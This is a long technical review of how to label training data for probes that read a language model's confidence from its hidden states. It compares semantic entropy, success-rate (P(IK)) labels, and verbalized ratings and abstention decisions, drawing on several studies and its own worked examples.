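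*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for sampled semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, while probes scored between 0.77 and 0.92. The paper attributes the gap mainly to models confidently repeating misconceptions. But the sampling was also narrower, with five answers at temperature 0.7, and average entropy was close to zero for both correct answers (0.060) and incorrect ones (0.115). The result therefore does not directly test labels made from ten samples at temperature 1.

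Estimating the spread from few samples adds noise to the label. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and other answers the remaining 10%, there is a 35% chance that ten samples all agree and the label is zero. Taking more samples reduces this error but requires proportionally more compute.

The model that groups the answers is another outside influence on the label. If it wrongly splits the six answers naming architect A into two groups of three, perhaps because half of them include a first name, the entropy of the bridge question rises from 0.90 to 1.31. When GPT-3.5 grouped long answers, its prompt contained the two answers but not the question, which often determines whether a difference matters. The entropy label therefore still contains external noise, which comes from errors about whether two answers match each other instead of errors about whether an answer matches a reference.

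Post-training, the tuning that turns a raw language model into an assistant, may make the label less useful by concentrating probability on fewer answers. Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired the calibration of models tuned with human feedback by dividing their raw scores by 2.5, as one would expect if tuning had made the probabilities too sharp. The results of Phillips and colleagues may reflect the same effect. For Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, a large share of questions, some answered correctly and some not, had a semantic entropy of zero. They did not compare the model with its version before post-training, so this could have another cause.

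Whatever the cause, a large number of zero-entropy questions is a problem for training. If they make up more than half of the training set, the median entropy is zero, and a threshold at the median labels a question "high entropy" even if only one sample in ten differs from the rest. Many of the labels then depend on the noise in a single draw. Sampling at a higher temperature would spread the answers out again, but it would also produce mistakes that the model does not make in normal use, and researchers would have to find the right temperature for each model.

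## The case for labelling by the chance of being right

People usually ask how confident a model is because they want to know whether to rely on its answer. A pharmacist checking a dose needs the probability that the answer is right, as does a program that chooses between a cheap model and an expensive one. The spread of a model's answers is only indirect evidence of that probability, so many researchers train the probe on graded answers. If the grading is sound and the probe is calibrated, about eight in ten answers with a score of 0.8 are right, and a user can act on the score directly.

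Kadavath and colleagues had another reason to prefer success rate to spread. They sampled 200 answers per question and tested whether entropy over the exact wordings separated the questions a model could answer from those it couldn't. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, entropy became a worse guide as the models grew, because larger models solved harder problems and often wrote varied correct programs. A success rate avoids this problem with questions that have several correct answers.

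### One answer or the whole question

This argument supports both correctness, which describes one answer, and P(IK), which describes the question. In the bridge example, where only architect B is right, P(IK) is 0.3. If the model has written "architect B", the user needs a score for that answer, which should be high. If the system is still deciding whether to answer, the best available estimate is 0.3. A probe that returns 0.3 whichever architect the model names has an average Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 on this question, and more training can't lower it. A probe that reads the finished answer could in principle reach zero.

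The success rate also depends on how the system picks its answer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the average success rate from three yes-or-no labels: whether the greedy answer is right, whether the most common of K sampled answers is right, and whether at least one of the K is right. For the bridge question, the greedy label is 0, and a majority vote will usually pick architect A, which is also wrong. But the chance that at least one of five samples is right is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. A probe trained to predict whether at least one sample is right would be far too confident for a system that shows the user a single answer.

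Temperature matters in the same way. If the first token decides which architect the model names, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the share of correct answers from 0.30 to 0.20. A developer should therefore collect the label under the settings the finished system will use.

### Training a model to predict its own success

Kadavath and colleagues trained a P(IK) predictor on their 30 graded samples per question by adding a "value head" to the model, a new output that converts the hidden state at the last token of the question into a single number. They trained the value head together with all the model's existing weights. They had also considered training the model to write its confidence as a percentage, but they saw no major gain on unfamiliar tasks in early experiments.

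Because the study trained the whole model, its results show how well a model can learn to predict its own success, but not how much of the necessary information it already had. A probe doesn't change the model, so when it works, the hidden states must already have contained the information, whereas the value head might work because training put the information there.

The researchers trained one copy of their 52-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA alone and another on TriviaQA, arithmetic, Python functions and LAMBADA, in which the model supplies the missing last word of a passage. They tested both copies on all four tasks and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems that neither copy had trained on.

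| Test task | AUROC, TriviaQA only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, TriviaQA only | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Training on trivia alone let the model rank arithmetic problems very well, but it helped little on LAMBADA or GSM8K. The probabilities transferred less well than the ranking. On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained model gave low values to nearly everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 is much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 0.5. Most of the improvement in the four-task columns comes from training on the tested tasks. Only the GSM8K row shows that broader training helps on an unfamiliar task, with AUROC rising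 from 0.624 to 0.752. Even there, the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

### Sampling noise in the label

As noted earlier, P(IK) labels become more precise with more samples. With n samples per question, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the true success rate. The error is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.5 with one sample, 0.16 with ten and 0.09 with thirty.

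This noise does less harm in training than those figures suggest. The errors average out, so a probe trained on one answer to each of 30,000 questions learns to estimate the same chance of being right as a probe trained on thirty answers to each of 1,000. The larger set of questions gives the probe more variety to learn from, but it requires 30,000 reference answers instead of 1,000. Kadavath and colleagues dealt with the noise partly by using unusually large training batches of 7,680 items.

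Testing is more sensitive to sampling error, especially when a threshold converts the share of correct samples into "known" or "not known". Suppose the threshold is one half and the model's true success rate on a question is 0.6, so the question should count as known. With ten samples, there is a 37% chance that no more than half are correct, in which case the question is labelled "not known" and a probe that correctly predicts "known" is marked wrong. With thirty samples, the chance is still 18%.

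This kind of noise complicates a result from Lugoloobi and colleagues, who trained linear probes at the end of the prompt to predict success rates on problems from the AMC, a mathematics contest for school students. One of their models, GPT-OSS-20B, has a setting for how much it reasons before answering. As this setting went from low to high, the rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the measured success rates fell from 0.58 to 0.40. The researchers conclude that success becomes harder to read from the hidden states when the model reasons for longer.

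The paper's baselines suggest another explanation. A predictor that used only word frequencies in the question also fell, from 0.42 to 0.25, and one that used only the question's length fell from 0.30 to 0.19. The questions were the same at every setting, so the label must have become harder to predict. If more reasoning lets the model solve nearly all the problems, its success rate varies little between them, and with only five samples per problem, much of the measured variation is noise. The hidden states still held information about how hard human students had found the same problems, and a probe for this scored 0.83 at the high setting.

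The researchers also report that the probe's AUROC for majority-vote success fell from 0.78 to 0.64. That figure is an average over three collections. One has just 30 questions, and the model got only two of them wrong at the high setting. When a small non-linear network replaced the linear probe, it scored 0.79, 0.67 and 0.76 at the three settings, which looks more like noise than a steady decline. Long reasoning may still make success harder to predict, but testing this would require harder problems and more samples.

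### Probes on unmodified models

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, came closer to showing what hidden states contain without extra training. They left six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters unchanged, recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question, and graded the greedy answer. Their probe is simpler than a logistic regression. It takes the average hidden state for questions the model answered correctly, subtracts the average for those it answered incorrectly, and uses the difference as a direction w. The score for a new question is

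score(h) = (h − m)·w / ‖w‖

where m is the midpoint between the two averages. The score is a position along a line, so it can rank questions but needs a further step to become a probability.

Directions learned from TriviaQA predicted success on other TriviaQA questions with AUROCs between 0.734 and 0.826. They did about as well at predicting success at naming the country a city belongs to (0.732 to 0.880) or a notable person's birth year (0.680 to 0.825). Training on 160 graded questions gave robust results, and training on 2,560 worked as well as training on the full set of more than 48,000. The work of collecting reference answers is therefore a smaller objection to this label than it first appears, at least within one broad domain.

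On GSM8K, the same directions scored between 0.499 and 0.601, close to guessing. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual and mathematical correctness may lie along different directions. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on mathematics directly and reached an average AUROC of 0.84 for the greedy answers of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so the low GSM8K scores come from poor transfer, not from a lack of signal in mathematics.

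*The Confidence Manifold* compares probes trained on correctness labels with measures that need no labels, such as the length of the hidden-state vector or its distance from neighbouring vectors. On TruthfulQA, the best supervised methods scored 0.757 to 0.890 across three models, while none of the label-free measures exceeded 0.621. Labels help, though the gap is not always so wide. On Mistral-7B, a more elaborate unlabelled method, which searches for a direction that gives consistent results on contrasting statements, reached 0.85, against 0.92 for a supervised probe.

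The label for these probes is also called correctness, but it differs from the label used for the others in this section. The researchers fed the models right and wrong answers from the dataset, instead of having the models write their own, and trained the probe to tell right answers from wrong ones. This is a useful test of whether the model represents a statement as false, but it doesn't directly measure how well the probe would catch the model's own mistakes.

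### Before and after the answer

If hidden states already predict success at the end of the question, how much does a probe gain by waiting for the answer? Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, trained correctness probes on hidden states from before and after the answer in five open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. The first hidden states came from the end of a prompt asking the model to estimate its chance of success, and the second from the end of a later prompt asking whether its finished answer was correct. The middle column of the table shows results for a third predictor, explained below.

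| Domain | Before answering | Before answering, distilled | After answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

Waiting until the model had answered raised the probe's AUROC by 3 to 9 points in every domain. The later hidden states reflect work the model did while answering, which a linear probe could not anticipate. Kale used greedy decoding, so the gain cannot come from seeing the outcome of a random draw. Mathematics gained the least, even though it involves the most work. Part of the improvement may also come from the grading. Kale counted factual answers as correct only if they matched a reference after minor clean-up, so an answer in an odd format counted as wrong, and a probe can respond to the format only once the answer exists.

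The distilled predictor is meant to provide this benefit before the model answers. Kale first trained a probe to predict correctness from the hidden states after the answer. That probe gave each training question a score t between 0 and 1. Kale then trained a ridge regression to predict t from the hidden state before the answer. The regression needs only the question, whereas reading a probe after the answer made each query use 2.2 to 2.5 times as many resources.

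Based on the averages in the table, distillation closed about 58% of the gap for factual recall, 72% for logic and 53% for mathematics. Kale reports 66%, 59% and 32%, which may be averages of separate percentages for each model. Either way, changing the label improved the probe while its input stayed the same. This is probably because t is smoother than a grade of 0 or 1. Two questions on which the model was almost equally likely to err get similar scores, even if it erred on only one. Kale also reports that distilled predictors trained on 25 examples beat ordinary probes trained on 25. This comparison favours distillation, because the probe that supplied the scores had learned from the full training set.

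### Grading errors and lucky guesses

Taking more samples reduces sampling noise but does nothing about a bad grader. Suppose the grader marks a share a of right answers wrong and a share b of wrong answers right. The label then approaches

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

instead of p. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.05, a question with a true success rate of 0.9 gets a label of about 0.73, however many answers the researcher samples. If a and b are the same for every question, the probe still ranks questions correctly and only its calibration suffers. In practice they vary, since a string comparison fails more often on names with several spellings, and the ranking then suffers too.

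Reference answers can also be wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues list a question about the birth year of the Russian painter Kazimir Malevich for which the reference answer is 1962, although Malevich died in 1935. The model answered 1961, and the researchers describe high-scoring errors like this as near misses by a year or a few years, but a model that gave the true year would also have been marked wrong.

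Even with perfect grading, a model can earn a high success rate without knowing anything. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. Of those hundred numbers, 25 are prime and 1 is neither prime nor composite, so a model that picks at random will be right 74% of the time. Multiple-choice questions have the same defect, and for that reason Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used only open questions. A researcher who knows the success rate g of pure guessing can estimate the share of cases in which the model knew the answer as

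(p − g) / (1 − g)

which is zero for the composite number. For most open questions nobody knows g.

The figure of 0.74 is useful to someone deciding whether to rely on the answer, because that is how often the answer will be right, but it doesn't show what the model knows. The example therefore undermines the name P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", more than it undermines the argument for training on it.

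### Confidence or an outside forecast

A more serious objection is that a probe may take the shortcut described earlier and only learn which topics are easy. It would then be like an outside forecaster who has studied the model's past results. The probe's weights would contain the knowledge of the model's weaknesses, and the model itself might have no estimate of its chances of being right.

Probes seem to do some of this. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that the directions learned from their smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to each other, which suggests that each had picked up cues specific to its dataset. In *The Confidence Manifold*, probes trained only on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other collections. Training on several collections and testing on one left out raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five chat-tuned models in the comparison.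 Narrow training data therefore explains much of the failure, and it may also explain much of why the correctness probes did worse than entropy probes on unseen tasks.

Recognising topics cannot fully explain these results. The TruthfulQA probes received both a right and a wrong answer to each question, so knowing that a topic was easy would not have helped them. Kadavath and colleagues also held the question fixed, but varied the context. Their model estimated an 18% chance that it could name the state whose rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. When a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, the estimate rose to 78%, although the training for P(IK) had used only questions without added context.

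Defenders of the label reply, correctly, that the probe receives only the model's hidden states, so it must be reading something the model computed. But the hidden state represents the question in enough detail for the model to answer it, so a forecaster who could predict success from the wording alone could probably do so from the hidden state too. To show that a probe measures the model's own confidence, researchers need to show that it predicts success better than a forecaster without access to the model's states.

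Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues ran such a test. They gave the outside forecaster a numerical summary of each question from a separate OpenAI embedding model, together with the target model's grades on TriviaQA. On further TriviaQA questions, the forecaster scored higher than the probe for five of the six models (0.852 to 0.804 for Llama 3.1 8B, for example). The probe scored higher only for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, by 0.826 to 0.759. On the four new collections other than GSM8K, the probe scored higher in 23 of 24 pairings of model and collection. The hidden states therefore seem to contain information about the model's abilities that carries over to new subjects. But the probe used a difference of averages, which is simpler than the forecaster's logistic regression and may transfer better whatever its input.

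Kadavath and colleagues ran a more direct test with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same design but different training data. They trained each model to predict its own success on TriviaQA, then compared the predictions on questions that only one of the two answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only model B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions only it got right and 0.409 on those only model A got right. Each model's predictions therefore partly reflected its own strengths, but the differences are only about 0.06.

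The researchers also trained each model to predict the other's success. Model B's success was predicted better by a predictor trained from model B (AUROC 0.872) than by one trained from model A (0.846). For model A's success, both predictors scored 0.863. The predictors evidently learned mostly how hard a question is for models of that kind, which a different model could also learn. The two models had similar training and often succeeded on the same questions, which left little room for a larger difference.

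Difficulty for models at least differs from difficulty for people. On the contest problems, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that, at every reasoning setting, their probes predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the human difficulty ratings did. The probe's score may also be connected to the model's behaviour. Some of the models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested occasionally replied "I don't know", although the prompt pressed them for an answer. The training labels counted these replies as wrong answers, yet the questions that produced them scored lower than questions the model tried and got wrong.

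For some users, it makes little difference whether the probe's output is confidence or a forecast. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained one probe for each of several models and sent each problem to the model with the highest value of p − λc, where p is the predicted chance of success, c is the model's cost and λ is the weight on cost. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this matched the 92% accuracy of the strongest setting at about 70% lower cost. The system works as long as new problems resemble the training problems, even if the probes have only learned which kinds of problem each model can solve. The difference matters when the problems change, or when someone cites the probe as evidence of what the model represents about its own knowledge.

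## The case for labelling by what the model says and acts on

A probe can predict a model's errors without finding anything that affects the model's behaviour, so anyone who wants to explain or predict that behaviour needs a different label. People judge each other's confidence by what they say and do. A man who is sure that a shop closes at six will say so when asked and won't ring to check, and he is no less confident if the shop closes at five. By the same reasoning, a model's confidence is whatever internal state shapes both the rating it gives an answer and whether it stands by that answer or withdraws it.

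This view suggests two labels, verbalized confidence and commitment. Commitment is 1 if the model keeps its answer when offered the chance to withdraw it, and 0 if it abstains. In the bridge example, the model rated architect A at 90%. If it also kept that answer, both labels would be high even though the answer is wrong. Each label needs only one more prompt per question, with no reference answer or repeated sampling.

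The main evidence comes from two papers by researchers at Google DeepMind. Kumaran and colleagues investigated how a model produces its confidence rating and what the rating measures, but they did not recommend it as a label for reliability. The later paper, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), warns against reading the rating as the probability that an answer is right. Their results support the behavioural labels only for someone who wants to know what the model will say or do.

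### Where the rating comes from

A model might work out its rating only when asked, by going back over the question and answer, or it might form an assessment while processing the answer and retrieve it later. Only in the second case would a probe at the end of the answer find a state that the model later uses to produce its rating.

Kumaran and colleagues compared these possibilities in Gemma 3 27B, using the prompt described earlier, in which the request for a rating follows the line break after the answer. The prompt ends with a colon, and the model then writes its confidence phrase.

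The first experiment used steering, which means adding a vector to a hidden state. The vector was the average hidden state for 25 answers rated "Almost certain" minus the average for 25 rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the vector did not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the line break raised the ratings of other answers, and subtracting it lowered them, with the strongest effect at layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, steering worked best at layers 30 to 35, which is consistent with an assessment that forms at the line break and reaches the colon in later layers. Steering had no effect at the token after the line break or at the token just before the answer.

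In a patching experiment, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, and the ratings fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original hidden state only at the line break at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring it only at the next token recovered nothing.

A swap experiment tested whether the restored state had only carried the content of the answer, which the model could then have judged afresh. The experiment transplanted the hidden state at the line break from one question to another. The recipient's rating rose when the donor answer had a high rating and the recipient answer a low one, and it fell in the reverse swap. These shifts were larger than those from swaps between answers with similar ratings, which measured how much disruption any foreign hidden state causes. Since the donor's question was unrelated, the transplanted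 state must have carried something about confidence that did not depend on the particular answer.

In the last test, Kumaran and colleagues traced how the information reaches the final colon of the prompt. A language model moves information between positions through attention, and researchers can block the link between any two positions. The test used a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. When they blocked the colon's links to the question and answer, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than when they blocked an irrelevant link. Blocking the colon's link to the line break changed about 21% of ratings, with the peak at layers 30 to 36. Blocking the line break's links to the answer changed about 20%, at layers 22 to 28. The information therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

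With the longer prompt, blocking the direct link from the line break to the colon had no effect, probably because the information could travel through the hundred or more tokens of instructions in between. Cutting every later position off from the last token of the answer changed half of the ratings, but 20% changed when the line break alone kept its link to that token. The line break is therefore an important relay, but some of the information takes other paths.

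These methods intervene in different ways and point to the same position, which is strong evidence that the signal exists before the request. Kumaran and colleagues state that their interventions kept hidden states within the natural range of variation, but their stronger steering setting fell slightly outside it. The steered states had a cosine similarity of about 0.992 to the unaltered states, while 95% of natural pairs exceed 0.998. Still, changes of the same size at the next token had no effect, so general disruption does not explain the results.

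The claim that the model forms the assessment automatically while answering goes a little beyond what the experiment shows. The prompt opens with a statement that the model will see a question and an answer it gave earlier. Because this comes before the line break, the model could already be reviewing the answer there rather than just writing it. Kumaran and colleagues argue that the hidden state would be the same if the model had just generated the answer, but that is true only if the same text comes before the answer. The prompt they used to generate the answers began with the rating instructions instead.

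They found similar patterns on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons in text before answering. In Magistral, patching and swaps at the line break still worked, but replacing the hidden state there with an average did not disrupt the ratings. Probes could read the rating from much of the reasoning text, so the model could probably retrieve it from elsewhere.

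### How much token probability explains

Kumaran and colleagues used six summaries of the token probabilities to test whether the rating simply reflects how probable the answer's tokens were. If it does, a probe trained on it is a roundabout way to read numbers that the model's last layer already provides. The best single summary, the lowest log-probability in the answer, explained 10.1% of the variance in ratings, and the length-adjusted mean explained 8.4%. All six together explained 10.0%, so they evidently carry much the same information.

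Hidden states explained far more, though the paper gives two figures that need separating. The 38% is a gain. The researchers fitted one regression to the six summaries and another to the summaries and the hidden state at the line break together, then took the difference:

unique share = R²(hidden state and summaries) − R²(summaries) = 0.38

Together, the two therefore explained about 48% of the variance at layer 40, where the gain was largest. The earlier R² of about 0.75 comes from the separate comparison of positions, where the probe used only the hidden state.

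A hidden state that explains 75% by itself should not explain only 48% with extra inputs, so the two regressions must have differed in how well they fitted. The regression that produced the 38% gain used a ridge penalty fixed at 1. The other analysis used a penalty chosen for good performance, although it read the hidden state at the token before the answer. With thousands of coordinates and 3,000 questions, a penalty of 1 probably led to overfitting, so the 38% is likely an underestimate. On either figure, token probability accounts for only a small part of the rating.

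The researchers interpret the remainder as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. That is plausible, but information beyond token probability is not necessarily information about whether the answer is correct. For the same model on TriviaQA, the ratings separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.71, slightly below the 0.75 for mean log-probability. Two sets of ratings for the same answers also agreed only moderately, so some of what the probe reads at the line break must be specific to one prompt rather than a stable assessment of the answer.

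### Ratings and the decision to stand by an answer

If the rating does not mainly reflect token probability and tracks correctness only moderately, it may be more closely related to what the model does next. Kumaran tested this in two phases. In the first, the model answered a question and then rated its answer in response to a separate prompt. In the second, the model saw the question and its answer again and chose between showing the answer to a fictitious user and abstaining. The prompts in the first phase did not mention this choice.

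The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B, all answering without written reasoning. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that Kumaran used in a four-option form, and MMLU-Pro, a set of harder exam questions with ten options. This gave eight pairings of model and question set. Each model rated its answers with the same ten phrases as the earlier study and, separately, with a number from 0 to 100.

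For comparison, Kumaran divided the raw scores by a temperature fitted on separate questions, then took the probability of the chosen option's token. The temperatures ranged from 3.4 to 7.8, which means the unadjusted probabilities were much too extreme.

Kumaran then calculated how well each measure predicted correctness and how well it predicted abstention on the same questions. The excess is the difference:

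excess = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

| Measure | AUROC for correctness | Excess | Median excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating by phrase | 0.53 to 0.65 | 0.05 to 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Rating by number | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Calibrated token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to 0.14 | 0.02 |

The median for numerical ratings excludes Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where nearly every rating was 100. In general, the ratings predicted whether the model would stand by an answer much better than whether the answer was right. Token probability predicted both about equally well. In every pairing, the models abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points, so their choices had some connection with the truth.

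Four reasoning models showed the same pattern on these two collections and two harder ones. The excess for ratings by phrase was positive in 15 of the 16 pairings of model and collection, with a median of 0.16. Token probability is a weaker comparison for these models because their reasoning has usually settled the answer before they write it, so the probability of the answer's token is close to 1. The rating predicted correctness better than token probability did in four of the seven pairings where Kumaran could compute both.

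### What a threshold can explain

A rating can predict abstention better than it predicts correctness even if it is only an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model's ratings are perfectly calibrated and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it abstains whenever the rating is below 0.5. The rating then predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Its AUROC for correctness is only 5/6, or about 0.83, because some highly rated answers are still wrong, including three in ten of those rated 0.7. The excess of 0.17 is larger than the median of 0.13 for ratings by phrase.

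Kumaran recognised the problem and tried to solve it by removing from each rating the part that token probability could account for. For each model and collection, a regression split the rating into two parts:

rating = a + b × token probability + residual

If token probability captures most of the evidence about correctness, the part of the phrase ratings it can't account for shows what else they contain. This residual still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64 in the main text and 0.67 in the supplement, but did not reliably predict correctness (median 0.49, range 0.40 to 0.58). The part of token probability that the ratings couldn't account for predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

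Kumaran argues that if the rating were just a noisy estimate of correctness, its residual would be noise and would predict neither correctness nor abstention. The argument works if the noise affects only the reported rating. But if the model abstains when the noisy rating falls below a threshold, as in Kumaran's description of this account, the noise also influences the decision. If the evidence about correctness and the noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and the threshold is the median rating, the noise alone predicts abstention with an AUROC of 0.83 but does not predict correctness, which is the pattern Kumaran attributes to a separate commitment signal.

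The residual analysis shows that the rating and the decision share something that the token probability doesn't capture and that is a poor guide to correctness. This could be a readiness to commit to an answer, or it could equally be a mistaken estimate of being right that the model uses for both. For example, a model that overestimates its knowledge of bridges will rate its answers about bridges highly and also stand by them. Kumaran allows that a subjective estimate of correctness can count as confidence even when it is badly calibrated, so the disagreement is partly about what to call the shared state, and the behavioural view requires only that the rating and the decision share it.

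Kumaran treats the residuals with an AUROC below 0.5 for correctness as especially informative, because a higher residual then went with more wrong answers. But this could happen simply because many ratings are tied. Suppose a model rates two answers at 0.95, and their token probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5. If the regression predicts ratings of 0.95 and 0.85, the residuals are 0 and 0.10, so the answer with the lower token probability gets the higher residual. Among tied ratings, the residual always ranks answers in the reverse order of token probability. Gemma 4 probably had many such ties on SimpleQA, because its calibration error of 0.35 and accuracy of 58% suggest an average rating near 0.93, and the highest possible rating was 0.95. Ties would also make the residual worse at predicting abstention, so they can't explain why it still predicted abstention.

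The test of behaviour is also fairly weak. The standard prompt for the second phase included instructions to be careful and to abstain if the model saw no clearly correct option. Choosing a letter under these instructions is close to rating the answer a second time, so some agreement between the rating and the choice is unsurprising. A decision with further consequences, such as whether to search for more information before answering, would better test what the model acts on.

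### Predicting the decision from hidden states

Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4's hidden states at the first position after the answer, before the choice between answering and abstaining appeared in the context. On SimpleQA, a probe trained on the later decision reached an AUROC of 0.94, while one trained on correctness reached about 0.66. The model's two ratings and its token probability together predicted the decision with an AUROC of about 0.82, so the hidden state contained information about the decision that these measures did not capture. For Gemma 3, the probes reached 0.95 for the decision and 0.64 for correctness.

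This makes commitment a far easier label to learn than correctness at the same position, as expected if the label depends on a judgement the model has already made. Kumaran also concludes that the signal emerges mostly after the model has committed to an answer, because a probe at the last token of the question predicted the decision with an AUROC of only 0.68. But that token comes before the list of options as well as the answer. Some of the rise to 0.94 could therefore come from reading the options, especially since the model makes its decision under an instruction to abstain if none is clearly correct.

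Kumaran used a steering experiment to test whether this kind of information can change the decision to abstain. Kumaran calculated one direction from hidden states for highly rated and poorly rated answers, and another from hidden states for answers with high and low token probability. In Gemma 4, the two directions overlapped moderately, with cosine similarities of 0.35 to 0.48 in the relevant layers. Kumaran removed this overlap from the rating direction and added the remainder to the hidden state at the last token of the abstention prompt. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model abstained on only 15% of questions without steering.

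The remainder of the token-probability direction also changed abstention, in line with an earlier experiment by Kumaran and others, so the decision does not depend on the rating's direction alone. Random directions of the same size would have been a stricter comparison than these two directions and an unsteered baseline. The experiment steered the model at the point where it makes the choice, which shows that the direction can influence the decision there, but not that the state after the answer normally does. Kumaran did not repeat the test in Gemma 3, whose two directions were too similar to separate (a cosine similarity of about 0.80).

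### How much the label depends on the request

If confidence is a state inside the model, different ways of asking about it should give similar results. In Kumaran's experiments, they often did not. On SimpleQA, the rank correlation between a model's phrase ratings and its numerical ratings of the same answers was between 0.36 and 0.51. On MMLU-Pro, it ranged from 0.46 for Qwen 3 to 0.03 for Gemma 3. A probe trained on Gemma 3's numerical ratings on MMLU-Pro would have been almost useless for predicting its phrase ratings.

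The commitment label also depends on the prompt's wording. When Kumaran removed the cautionary sentences from the abstention prompt, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%. The ratings still predicted the decision to abstain better than they predicted correctness, so that relationship does not depend on the warning. But more than a third of GPT-4o's responses changed from abstaining to answering, so a probe trained under one prompt would misplace the boundary between the two under the other prompt.

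The form of an answer also affects its rating. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave answers to five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and asked only for the probability that each answer was correct. On TriviaQA, the models rated the main reference answer 0.114 higher on average than an alternative correct form of the same answer. The main form matched the models' own correct answers in 77% of cases and the alternative in 18%, so familiarity may explain the higher rating.

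Across four collections, models rated a correct answer only 0.056 higher than another model's wrong answer to the same question. Changing the form of a correct answer could move the rating about twice as much as replacing it with a plausible wrong one. When a model had answered wrongly, it rated its own answer 0.044 higher than another model's wrong answer, although the prompt did not identify the source of either. A probe at the last token of the answer could learn these preferences for particular wordings and still predict the label well.

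Comparisons between ratings and token probability also depend on the prompt. Kim and Kang kept each answer and its rating fixed and measured the answer's token probability after different prompts. After the prompt that had produced the answer, token probability detected correct answers with an average AUROC of 0.757, compared with 0.702 for the rating. After the bare question, its AUROC was only 0.568. Kumaran measured non-reasoning models' token probabilities in the prompt that produced the answer, and the advantage found for token probability agrees with Kim and Kang's result for that condition. The advantage may not hold in other contexts.

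When a model's ratings bunch near the top of the scale, a probe can have almost nothing to learn from, even when the request stays the same. Gemma 4 gave a usable numerical rating for 296 of 500 MMLU-Pro questions, and 292 of those ratings were 100. Magistral chose "Almost certain" for about 92% of its answers on TriviaQA. To get enough contrast, Kumaran and colleagues collected ratings for 5,000 questions and kept 3,000, including every answer rated 0.7 or below. Training on this selection helps a probe find the relevant direction, but the probe's average output will be too low for ordinary questions, where high ratings are more common.

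A finer label may be available from the model's probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues worded their ten phrases so that each began with a different token, which allows a researcher to read the probability of every phrase before the model chooses one. The average rating is then

expected rating = Σ q_k m_k

where q_k is the probability of phrase k and m_k is the midpoint of its range. Suppose the model gives "Almost certain" a probability of 0.9 for one answer and 0.6 for another, with "Highly likely" taking the rest. Both answers would ordinarily get a label of 0.95, but their expected ratings are 0.94 and 0.91. This would separate many tied answers, though it would not make the ratings less sensitive to the request.

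### Reasoning before the rating

Most of these ratings came from models that had to answer without reasoning. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested whether reasoning makes the rating more informative. They gave 270 factual and mathematical questions to DeepSeek R1-32B and controlled how much it wrote before answering. They cut it off if it reached the limit, and added the word "Wait" to make it continue if it was about to stop early.

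With no reasoning, the rating had an AUROC of 0.56 for correctness, barely better than guessing. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.80, and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. The average rating stayed near 95% for correct answers but fell to about 80% for wrong ones.

Part of this change could reflect the different answers the model reached after reasoning. The factual questions give a cleaner comparison because accuracy hardly changed, from 51% to 53% with about 220 tokens. The AUROC of the rating still rose from 0.66 to 0.84. This made the rating from a single reasoned answer almost as informative as semantic entropy, which scored 0.89 on these questions using ten short answers sampled without reasoning and a similar number of tokens.

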